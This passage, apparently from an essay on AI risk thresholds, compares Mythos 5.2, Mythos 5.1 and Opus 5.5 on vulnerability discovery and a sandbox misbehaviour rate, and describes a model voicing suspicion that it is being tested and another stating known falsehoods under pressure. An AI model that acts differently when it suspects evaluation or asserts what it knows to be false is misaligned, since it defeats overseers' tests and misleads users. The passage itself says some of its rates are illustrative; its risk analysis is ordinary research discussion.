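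These rates are made up, but the concern behind them is reasonable. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results on Mozilla's measures of vulnerability discovery. Customers may also give a better model more work. And the 3.1% could understate what happens outside tests, since Mythos 5.2's outputs mention suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models.

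Other risks can rise. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes a trial in which teams of biologists worked with the model for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing their reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below its next biological threshold, but the risk still grew as the model improved. Honesty can also change separately, and a sandbox test would not show it. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models, as it more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false.

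In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supports its overall assessment of misalignment with eight separate claims rather than any one of these results. The claims include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model were misaligned. The sandbox result is much more relevant to some of these claims than to others. Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that it "remains" low.

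The comparison with Opus 5.5 is closer. If capability is the share of known vulnerabilities rediscovered and risk is the sandbox rate, Mythos 5.2 scores 89.6/3.1, or 28.9, and Opus 5.5 scores 81.3/3.3, or 24.6. About 40% of Mythos 5.2's lead comes from the difference between 3.1% and 3.3%. With 1,000 scenarios per model, that would be 31 incidents against 33, which could easily be chance. The rest of the lead comes from skill at finding software flaws, which would help an attacker as much as a defender.

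A limit of 5% on this behaviour would be easier to defend. It would exclude Mythos 5 and admit the other two without requiring anyone to know which of them is safer. A company that wanted its own code checked could then choose Mythos 5.2 because it finds about 150 more flaws, provided the company had separate limits for misuse and for the other ways an agent can go wrong.
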